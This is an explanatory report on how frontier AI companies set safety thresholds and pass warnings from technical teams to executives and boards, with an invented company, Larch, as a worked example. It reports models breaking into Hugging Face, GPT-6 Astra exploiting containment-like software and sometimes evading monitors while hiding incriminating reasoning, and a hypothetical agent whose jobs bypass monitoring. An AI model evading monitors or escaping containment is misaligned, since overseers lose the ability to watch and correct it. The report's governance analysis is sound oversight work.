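When people have to meet a target, they may find ways to improve the number without improving safety, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose Larch wants reviewers to look at 95 percent of alerts within 30 minutes. The system produces 400 alerts a day, and the reviewers can reach only 300 in time, so they score 75 percent. The team then makes the system less sensitive, so it produces only 300 alerts a day. The score rises to 100 percent, but nobody reviews the 100 cases that no longer trigger alerts, and some of them may be serious.

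This can happen without any dishonesty. The team may sincerely believe that the lost alerts were false alarms, and it may be right about most of them. Larch can check whether serious cases are being missed by having someone outside the team read a random sample of activity that produced no alert. It should report the number of serious cases in that sample, a lagging indicator, alongside the review time, a leading one.

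The other measures have similar weaknesses. A manager can reduce the number of overdue repairs by moving their due dates, so Larch should count from the original date. A team can raise the share of monitored use by leaving a difficult category out of the total, so Larch should recalculate earlier figures whenever the categories in the total change. Staff who know when a stopping drill is scheduled can prepare for it, so some drills should be unannounced.

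Pay makes these problems worse. If a manager's bonus depends on having few Tier 3 events, staff who report near misses will cost that manager money, and they will probably learn to report fewer. Larch could instead reward staff for finding failures early and repairing them on time. It would have to expect reported failures to rise at first, and would need to tell its executives in advance that this isn't necessarily bad news.

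## Setting limits and agreeing the response in advance

An indicator is useful only if someone has to act on a bad result. So a company has to write down in advance what the limit is, what happens when a model reaches it, and who is responsible for the response. If it waits for a worrying result, the people deciding will already know what the company would lose from a delay, and that may influence their decision.

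### From a test score to a duty

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the steps most clearly for biology. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have reached the danger level the company calls High. For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert who outperforms 80 percent of other experts. On a set of virology problems, for example, the threshold is 31 percent, and Astra scored 56 percent. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treated it as High. The company's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards against misuse before a model at that level is released.

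These steps involve judgment even when the thresholds are numbers. Astra refused to answer many questions on one of the tests, which had a threshold of 80 percent. It scored 63 percent if refusals count as wrong and 90 percent if they count as right. OpenAI used the higher score, the cautious choice because a model may refuse questions it could answer.

The next level, Critical, has no obvious human baseline. In one test, a model predicts how small changes to a protein affect the protein's function. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, where 1 is perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.30 and Astra scored 0.40, so two more gains of that size would reach the threshold. OpenAI admits that such a number is hard to set.

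### Levels at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google uses three kinds of level. It calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. In April 2026, it introduced tracked capability levels, which mark abilities that could lead to "significant" but not severe harm. An alert threshold should warn Google that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI researcher, welcomes the tracked levels because they start risk management earlier. But it points out that the tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google doesn't explain the difference.

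When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually centers on safeguards. If Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it can instead move the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the old threshold was too cautious, but it would also let a company avoid acting on an inconvenient warning. When a model reaches a critical level, Google requires a safety case. It may not decide which safeguards to use until then, because it says it can't always anticipate what future models will need.

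OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In hacking, a model could reach High by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It could reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many hardened systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would meet a Critical standard, the framework calls for it to "halt further development".

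*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic's earlier policy tied each capability threshold to a preset package of security and deployment controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also committed to pausing the training of powerful models in some circumstances. It weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic now relies mainly on arguments in its Risk Reports that its safeguards keep the risk low, and no longer prescribes the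 same controls for every model that crosses a threshold.

| Company | What it has fixed in advance | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | An assessment and a response plan at an alert threshold; a safety case at a critical level | Which safeguards to use, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI | Safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical; a halt while no Critical standard exists | When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
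| Anthropic | A published argument about overall risk every three to six months | Which controls a capability requires, and usually whether to pause |

### Fixed rules or judgment

The best reason for a fixed rule is that the company writes it before a particular launch is at stake. Staff also know which safeguards to start building, and outsiders can tell when the company breaks the rule. An argument that the risk is contained is harder to check, especially when the company both writes it and decides whether it is good enough.

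But a fixed rule can fail if the measurement behind it is poor. A company could stop useful work because of a badly chosen test score, or carry on with a dangerous model because its score was one point below the limit. A list of controls can also become outdated, whereas an argument can take account of how people will use the model and which safeguards have failed.

Anthropic objected to binding itself alone for a different reason. It argued in February that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the strongest security requirements by itself. Its February policy kept a narrower promise to delay development,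 which applies if Anthropic leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Critics reply that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft of the policy, told Time magazine that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Every company can also point to a less careful rival, so accepting this excuse from one company means accepting it from all of them.

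OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is some evidence for the critics, because it shows that a leading company can slow down alone and still release its model soon afterward. It is weak evidence about a year-long pause, which Anthropic has more reason to fear. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails already prevent the misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

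OpenAI now accepts part of Anthropic's argument. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company wrote that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and it proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards at each shared threshold. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, though OpenAI hasn't decided how a model would pass.

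Until such rules exist, a company can combine the two approaches by fixing a default response in advance and allowing senior managers to depart from it only in writing, with reasons, and before the deadline for acting. This keeps some flexibility but requires managers to justify inaction.

### Calculating an alert threshold

A default response also needs to start early enough for staff to carry it out. Suppose Larch, the invented company, decides that no model may score above 80 points on its hacking test without a new set of safeguards. Its models' scores rise by 4 points a month. The next review is 3 months away, the safeguards take 2 months to build, and a measured score may be 5 points too low.

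If Larch does nothing today, its next chance to notice a problem comes in 3 months. If it starts building then, the safeguards will be ready 2 months later. The model could gain 20 points in those 5 months (4 × 5), on top of the 5 points the test may have missed. Larch can therefore wait for the next review only if today's score is no higher than 55:

alert threshold = limit − monthly growth × (months to next review + months to build safeguards) − measurement error

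55 = 80 − 4 × (3 + 2) − 5

To check the result, take a model that scores 55 but has a true score of 60. Its true score reaches 72 at the next review and 80 two months later, just as the safeguards become ready.

With six months between reviews, the alert threshold falls to 43 (80 − 4 × 8 − 5). Larch does less testing, but it has to start building safeguards for much weaker models, some of which may never become dangerous.

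| Larch's arrangements | Alert threshold |
|---|---|
| Review in 3 months, 2 months to build safeguards, error of 5 | 55 |
| Review in 6 months instead | 43 |
| Review in 1 month instead | 63 |
| Safeguards already built, review in 3 months | 63 |
| Error reduced to 2, review in 3 months | 58 |

In this example, having the safeguards ready gains as much room as moving from quarterly to monthly reviews. It may also be the better choice, since the model will eventually need the safeguards if it keeps improving.

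Larch can also use the formula to find the latest safe date for its next review. A model that scores 50 has 25 points left after allowing for error, or 6.25 months of growth. Subtracting 2 months for the safeguards leaves 4.25 months, so a review in 3 months is soon enough, but one in 6 months would be too late.

The response at the alert threshold should be cheap and easy to reverse, because some alerts will be false. Larch might agree on these responses:

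| Measured score | Response |
|---|---|
| 55 or below | Continue, and test again at the next review |
| Above 55 and below 75 | Start building the safeguards within a week, and test every month |
| 75 or above, safeguards tested and running | Continue within the uses that the safeguards cover |
| 75 or above, safeguards not ready | Stop training the model further, and restrict its use to safety work |

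The strictest response starts at 75 and not 80, because a model that scores 75 may already have a true score of 80.

### When growth is not steady

The formula assumes that scores rise by the same amount each month. If growth speeds up, the alert threshold has to be lower, and long review intervals become much riskier. Suppose the monthly gains are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points. They total 30 points over five months, so the alert threshold is 45 (80 − 30 − 5). With six-month reviews, Larch has to look eight months ahead. If the monthly gain keeps growing by one point, the gains total 60 points and the threshold falls to 15.

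Scores can also jump from one model to the next. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench test, models try to exploit software similar to the software OpenAI uses to contain its own systems. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 1 of 22 targets and Astra on 10, a rise from about 5 percent to 45 percent. A company with an alert threshold of 30 percent and a limit of 40 percent would have gone from no alert to a breach in one step.

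Larch should therefore replace "monthly growth times months" with the largest rise it considers plausible before the safeguards are ready. If it expected a single 41-point jump, like the one on Sandbox Bench, its alert threshold would be 34. It should also test saved versions of the model during training, so that it can detect part of the jump before the model is finished.

Growth also appears to stop once models reach a test's top score, so Larch would then need to estimate growth from a harder test.

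If the formula gives a threshold below the current model's score, the alert is overdue and Larch should start building at once. If scores rose by 16 points a month, the threshold in the original example would be −5, and no model could score below it. Larch would then have to review more often or keep the safeguards running permanently. Under its own framework, Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for its safety buffer.

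The measurement error should be treated with the same caution, because it includes more than random variation. On OpenAI's test of laboratory knowledge, Astra's score changed by 27 points depending on how refusals alone were treated.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI's response to Astra's hacking ability is the most public test so far of a limit a company set in advance. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached the Critical level, based on several days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only High.

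OpenAI extended its monitoring, moved Astra into isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

The training pause had more than one cause. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then cleared these jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the same period. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this OpenAI's first pause of this kind over safety. OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks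 later, it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure.

The incident would have been a good reason to pause even if OpenAI had never defined a Critical level, so it is unclear how much the preset limit contributed. The extra restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the limit worked, because they followed directly from the August 7 finding.

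| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases its first model that it treats as High for hacking |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| August 7 | It can't rule out that Astra is Critical, and restricts work on the model |
| August 18 | It announces the two-week training pause; its largest planned run remains on hold |
| August 28 | It restarts the large run |
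| September 1 | It designates Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The designation required judgment because the definition sets no numerical threshold. In the attacks on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but did not suggest how to proceed. Astra broke into one version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

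Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a minimum, so OpenAI could probably have defended leaving Astra at High. It chose the more cautious reading, although by then it also believed the safeguards were good enough for release.

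Those safeguards included better refusals. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could be tricked into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI also added classifiers, limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and used automated monitors to stop unauthorized actions. But the monitors, one of its main safeguards, had become less reliable for a more capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to, though OpenAI hadn't seen this as a general pattern in ordinary work.

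### The safeguards OpenAI hadn't written down

The OpenAI framework in force when Astra appeared dates from April 2025. It includes a rule for stopping in the case of Critical models but doesn't describe the safeguards that would let the company start again. OpenAI therefore had to decide which safeguards were enough while a valuable model was waiting for release.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published in the newsletter AI Lab Watch when the updated framework came out, called the standard for High models "super vague" because a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk could apply equally well to any level of danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as setting stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" meant. In September 2026, OpenAI used the same phrase to justify releasing its first Critical model.

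OpenAI had treated its models as High for hacking since February 2026, which gave it about six months' warning. It could fairly say that nobody knew in 2025 exactly which controls Astra would need, but it could have used those six months to write at least a provisional standard, covering things such as the isolation, monitoring and refusal rates that a Critical model would need. Its framework already takes this approach to AI that improves itself, where OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the protections for Critical by the time a model reaches High.

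The order of events also limited the stopping rule's effect. OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before it made the designation, and it declared the safeguards sufficient on the same day as the designation. Most of the delay came from precautions it took before the formal limit applied. Larch could avoid this ambiguity by making "cannot rule out" the trigger for the full response.

On August 18, OpenAI promised to develop its Preparedness Framework further, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. The revised version doesn't appear to have come out by early December. On September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The posts on its *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 include a new tool for stopping AI jobs and an updated description of how its models should behave,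 but no new Preparedness Framework. The account of its safeguards that OpenAI published on November 18 has a different title. OpenAI has described what it did for Astra, but it has apparently not published a general standard for the next Critical model.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, has specified in much more detail how measurements lead to responses. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which started in 2000, plant operators report a set of performance indicators every quarter, and the NRC rates each result green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern.

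One indicator counts unplanned scrams, which are rapid reactor shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation over the past four quarters. Up to 3 is green, more than 3 is white, more than 6 is yellow and more than 25 is red. If a reactor had 4 scrams in 8,000 hours, its rate would be 3.5 (4 × 7,000 / 8,000), which is white.

NRC inspectors also find problems that the indicators don't measure, and they give each one a color based on its importance for safety. Where they can calculate how much a problem adds to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, it is green if it adds less than one in a million. The next two boundaries are each ten times the one before, so a problem is red if it adds more than one in ten thousand.

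The NRC then combines the colors in an "action matrix", which sets its response. In simplified form, the matrix as it stood in 2025 was:

| Column | What puts a plant there | The NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee response | Only green results | Routine inspections |
| Regulatory response | One or two white results | An extra inspection of the causes and the repairs |
| Degraded performance | One yellow result, or three white ones in the same area | A broader inspection, and a meeting with senior NRC managers |
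| Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | One red result, several yellow ones, or serious problems that spread or persist | A much larger inspection, and possibly legal orders |
| Unacceptable performance | The NRC loses confidence that the plant can operate safely | The plant may not operate |

The NRC can depart from the matrix, but only if its top staff official approves the departure and documents the reasons. Frontier AI companies could adopt a similar rule without waiting for a regulator to require it.

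The process is being revised. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to change it to reduce "unnecessary burdens", as part of an overhaul due by November 2026. A company that wants to borrow specific limits should therefore check the NRC's latest manual.

An AI company would find the NRC's numbers harder to copy than its structure. The NRC can base its bands on decades of operating records from similar reactors, while an AI company may have only a few models to compare. A reactor also doesn't become several times more powerful between quarterly reports, so the NRC doesn't need the growth term in Larch's formula.

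Even with good data, a green result covers only what somebody has measured. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's indicators had all been green. Larch should therefore keep looking for unfamiliar problems even when every score is below its alert threshold.

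## What technical teams, safety committees and executives examine

A limit agreed in advance works only if the people who must act on it get the relevant facts. Testing one model can produce thousands of results, while a chief executive may have an hour to decide whether to release it. Each level of management therefore sees less detail than the level below, and somebody has to choose what to leave out.

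### What each level needs to see

Technical teams need the raw results, including tests that went wrong and unanswered questions. Nineteen days after publishing its system card for Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because the original evaluations had a configuration error. HealthBench doesn't measure catastrophic risk, but a similar error could affect a test of weapons-related capabilities, and reviewers would be unlikely to find it unless they examined the settings as well as the score.

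A safety committee has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It can't repeat the tests, so it needs the evidence for the technical team's conclusion and the best evidence against it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for example, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning also reveals less incriminating information, so if the flags depend partly on that reasoning, some of the improvement could come from weaker detection. OpenAI included both findings in the overview of its system card, and a committee that received only the first would probably be too confident.

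Executives need to know what they are deciding, what the alternatives are, and how much risk they would accept with each option. A long list of scores encourages them to second-guess the specialists, and a single recommendation leaves them with no alternatives to compare. They should also get a written estimate of what a delay would cost, because the cost will influence them anyway and others can question a written figure.

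### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's safety committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee appoints members to renewable one-year terms. They also appoint the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group.

The group works mainly from two documents. The first, a Capabilities Report, contains the results of the automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. After reading it, the group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower, deeper studies.

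The second, a Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each. It also covers how well those safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any important limits of the evidence. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

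Under Appendix B of the framework, the chief executive or the designated person makes the final decisions, including whether to deploy the model and accept the residual risk. They can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse their decisions.

The two reports would give the group most of what it needs, but Appendix B doesn't require the group to pass on a minority view. Because the chair settles disagreements, a group split almost evenly could send the chief executive a single confident recommendation. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI's newer procedure for training runs does require a written dissent report.

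OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to document why it accepts a model's risk, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. For instance, an executive could accept a risk only while monitoring covers at least 95 percent of a model's work. Staff would then know to bring the decision back to the executive if coverage fell below that level.

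In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) also planned a monthly report from its Preparedness team to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The report would combine test results, observed misuse, forecasts and possible protective steps. The group's chair, the leadership or the board could change how often the team sent it.

The 2025 version ties its main reports to particular deployments and doesn't mention a monthly one. OpenAI still promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but someone has to notice that evidence. With a monthly report, senior leaders would have a regular chance to learn of a slow decline in the safeguards, even when no launch was near.

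Accounts also differ on whether the team that was supposed to write it still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

Outsiders can't see how the chain worked for Astra. When OpenAI warned on August 7 that the model might be Critical, and when it judged on September 1 that its safeguards were sufficient, it didn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or identify who accepted the remaining risk. The group may have recommended both conclusions, or executives may have overruled it on one.

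### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's chain is built around the Risk Report, so it considers the whole company as well as individual models. Anthropic's policy describes four steps:

1. Specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticize the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
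3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in overseeing the company.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions about developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, and checks whether the safety work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of possible violations and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

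The third step is the best part of this design because executives see the objections directly, not through the drafters' account of them. Anthropic also shares the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, so specialists who criticized the draft may be able to see whether the final version addressed their objections.

The policy requires the report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which is the right question for an executive. But it doesn't require a comparison with alternatives, such as a two-month delay or a release to fewer users. A model's benefits may outweigh its risks even when a short delay would remove most of those risks and give up few of the benefits.

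The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This is a sensible precaution, since competition makes that argument tempting.

Under the written policy, decisions made between Risk Reports get less scrutiny. The officer still has to approve relevant ones, but the policy describes no similar round of staff criticism. If the company makes a decision soon after one report, the full process might not follow for months.

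Outsiders can't easily tell how much difference the criticism makes. The disagreement over the misalignment rating that became public in August is good evidence that staff raised serious objections, but weak evidence of how carefully the two executives considered them.

### Other companies' arrangements

Google DeepMind has a forum called Launch Review. Google relies on judgment to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, so anyone who later reviews a launch decision will need to know the reasons for it as well as the outcome.

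Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the executives responsible for its AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision on a high-risk model. They receive assessments of the model before and after safeguards are applied, with a recommendation. Under Amazon's framework from the same month, any result above a critical threshold goes to the chief security officer, company lawyers and the senior vice president of the team that developed the model, so people who don't run that team also see it.

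### One indicator at every level

Suppose Larch, the invented company, measures how much of its AI agents' internal activity its monitoring system covers. Coverage was 98 percent in August but had fallen to 91 percent at the end-of-September check. If coverage is below Larch's limit of 95 percent, the company pauses the unmonitored work within 24 hours unless the chief executive decides otherwise and gives reasons in writing.

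The technical team starts by splitting up the total. Larch's agents worked for 100,000 hours in September.

| Where the agents worked | Hours | Monitored hours | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older systems | 90,000 | 88,200 | 98 percent |
| Research cluster opened on September 11 | 10,000 | 2,800 | 28 percent |
| Total | 100,000 | 91,000 | 91 percent |

The older systems are as well monitored as before, but jobs that Larch R starts on the new cluster bypass the monitoring. Larch R is the company's strongest internal model and recently got permission to start training runs without human approval. Its jobs on the new cluster account for 7,200 unmonitored hours. Staff can still examine 6,100 of these hours through ordinary activity logs, but there is no record of the other 1,100.

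The repair will take two weeks. The cluster had 360 unmonitored hours a day in September (7,200 / 20), so leaving it running during the repair would add about 5,000 more (360 × 14 = 5,040). Pausing it would delay Larch 2's planned November release by about two weeks.

Each level should then get a short account that contains what it needs for its own decision.

| Level | The line it should read | The decision it should take |
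|---|---|---|
| Technical team | "Coverage is 91 percent; the limit is 95. Older systems: 98. New cluster: 28. Larch R's jobs bypass the monitor, and 1,100 hours have no logs." | Report the breach the same day, examine the surviving logs and begin the repair |
| Safety committee | "We are below the limit because of one cluster, where our strongest model starts its own jobs. We can't check 1,100 hours of its work." | Find the safeguard inadequate and recommend pausing the cluster; record that one of the five members wants to pause Larch R everywhere |
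| Chief executive | "Choose today: pause the cluster and delay Larch 2 by two weeks (four members); pause Larch R everywhere (one member); or continue, with about 5,000 more unmonitored hours." | Pause the cluster, and accept in writing the risk of using Larch R elsewhere |
| Board | "Monitoring fell below its limit because one cluster was mostly uncovered. We have paused it. We can't reconstruct 1,100 hours, and one committee member wanted a wider pause." | Decide whether the response is adequate, and ask for an independent check before the cluster restarts |

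The dissenting member reasonably argues that during the 1,100 hours Larch R could have changed code that other systems use, so pausing one cluster might not contain the damage. The majority can reply that monitoring still covers 98 percent of the work elsewhere, and that Larch has no evidence of tampering. The chief executive can partly address the objection by ordering that Larch R be paused everywhere immediately if the logs show any attempt to interfere with the monitoring.

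### How a warning gets lost

If the new cluster had accounted for only 3,000 of the 100,000 hours, with the same 28 percent coverage, overall coverage would have been 95.9 percent ((97,000 × 0.98 + 3,000 × 0.28) / 100,000). Larch would have stayed within its limit, and nobody above the technical team might have heard that its strongest model was working mostly unobserved.

Larch should therefore apply the limit to each system and always report the worst result beside the average. It would still need some judgment for very small systems, because missing one hour out of ten lowers coverage to 90 percent. What the agents can do matters more than how long they work, so an hour when an agent can start training runs deserves more attention than one when it can only summarize documents.

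A warning can also weaken each time a report is summarized, even if every summary is accurate. The technical team might write that coverage on the new cluster is 28 percent. The committee reports this as "91 percent overall, with one gap under repair", and the chief executive reads "monitoring slightly below target, repair under way". Each statement is true, but a chief executive who sees only the last one has little reason to stop anything.

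Caveats are easy to lose in the same way. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI expanded its explanation of what its alignment tests can't show, adding that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. A reader who saw only the original results could have drawn too strong a conclusion from Astra's clean scores.

Dissent is particularly likely to be left out of a summary, because the person writing it has often just won the argument. Larch could let anyone who disagrees write two sentences that go to the chief executive unchanged. Sending every comment, as Anthropic's policy appears to require, protects against selective editing, but an executive may not read a hundred pages of comments. The best arrangement is probably a short list of the objections that would change the decision if they were right, with the full comments attached.

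These reviews work only if staff voice their objections. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 wrote to the Safety Advisory Group, among others, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if conduct considered normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone else would have to guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organizations.

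The letter gives only their side. They deny leaking information to the press and believe their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. They don't identify a specific warning that failed to reach the group. But the group has few ways to detect such a failure, because staff could raise no objections in a meeting whether they were satisfied or frightened.

### Who should accept the risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both give executives the final decision. Their policies mostly state this authority without justifying it, but they suggest several reasons for it.

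One reason to involve executives is that they control the money and staff. OpenAI makes the same leaders responsible for accepting risks and for providing the resources to carry out its framework. A committee that could demand new safeguards but couldn't pay for them might make good decisions that nobody implemented. Someone also has to settle conflicts within the company. Anthropic says its safety goals can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

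Another advantage of executive authority is speed. OpenAI's rule against a "filibuster" prevents the Safety Advisory Group from blocking a decision by failing to make one. This can help safety, because leaders can stop a dangerous model without waiting for the group to meet. Executive authority also makes it clearer who is to blame for a decision, since members of a committee that decides together can each claim to have had doubts.

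The main objection is that executives also answer for revenue and release dates. They see the effects of a delay immediately, while a catastrophe may never happen even if they take a reckless risk. OpenAI's executives cited release dates when two employees warned them about weak security.

The committee may not be independent enough to correct for this. A member who opposes too many launches could lose their seat within a year. The 2023 framework called for leadership to consult the board about appointments to the Safety Advisory Group, but Appendix B no longer includes this provision. The board can reverse a decision, but that helps only if the directors learn about the problem in time.

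The conflict is worst when one executive both sets the schedule and accepts the risk of keeping to it. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the departing safety head's role. This executive may be able to move researchers onto safety work more quickly, but could also settle alone a disagreement that two executives would have had to argue out in front of the chief executive. Under Appendix B, the chief executive could also designate this person to accept the risk.

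OpenAI's procedure for training runs gives the head of safety and the chief scientist separate vetoes. This offers some protection, though less if one of them reports to the other.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must make the decision together, but the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The officer also carries out and interprets the policy, and so may have to judge the results of their own earlier choices.

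No company can completely separate responsibility for the schedule from responsibility for risk, since the chief executive ultimately holds both. But it can at least keep the decision on whether to pause away from whoever runs the launch. At Larch, the head of research wants to release Larch 2 in November and needs the new cluster to do it, so they should explain the downsides of a pause but have no power to reject one.

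Larch could also let the safety committee stop work temporarily. The committee could pause the cluster for 72 hours by majority vote, and only the chief executive could end the pause early, with written reasons. If the chief executive did nothing, the pause would continue until the board had heard from both sides. This would prevent the chief executive from accepting the risk by ignoring the committee's advice, without letting the committee block a launch indefinitely.

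## What the board examines

A board of directors meets a few times a year, and most of its members have other jobs, so it can't repeat the safety committee's work. It can check whether the executives are keeping to the company's limits and step in when they aren't.

### What directors can follow, and how often

A board mostly needs to know how managers have handled a danger, and directors can judge that without being AI specialists. A director who doesn't know whether a score of 56 percent on a virology test is alarming can still see that a repair has missed its deadline for three consecutive quarters.

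| What the board watches | What the regular report should contain | What shouldn't wait for the next meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of agreed limits | Each breach, how long it lasted, and whether it has happened before | A breach that managers haven't corrected in the agreed time |
| Risks accepted by executives | Who accepted each risk, why, and when the acceptance ends | A risk accepted against the safety committee's advice |
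| Overdue safeguards | How late each one is, counted from the original date | A late safeguard that a model already in use depends on |
| Serious incidents | What happened, who was harmed, and what is still unknown | Any incident that the company must report to a regulator |
| Reports of non-compliance, meaning claims that staff broke the company's safety rules | The number, subject and outcome, including unproven reports | A confirmed report that involves a serious safety risk, or any report about a top executive |
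| Disagreement among experts | The objection in the words of the person who made it | An objection to something that will happen before the board next meets |

Every accepted risk needs an end date. Otherwise a temporary exception can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

A quarterly report is a reasonable minimum, since SB 53 already requires large developers to share employees' safety reports with directors that often. But the most serious problems need to reach directors sooner. The new research cluster at Larch, the invented company, produced 360 unmonitored hours of agent activity a day. If the gap had opened just after a board meeting and the directors had learned of it 90 days later, 32,400 hours of activity would have gone unmonitored. Larch should tell its directors about anything in the right-hand column within two days.

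The board should be able to stop a release, a training run, the internal use of a model, or an executive's continued acceptance of a particular risk. The power to dismiss the chief executive is not an adequate substitute. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Although the board had the legal authority to fire him, employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. A 30-day delay to one model would give employees and investors much less reason to resist, so directors are more likely to order one and to keep their seats afterward.

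### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

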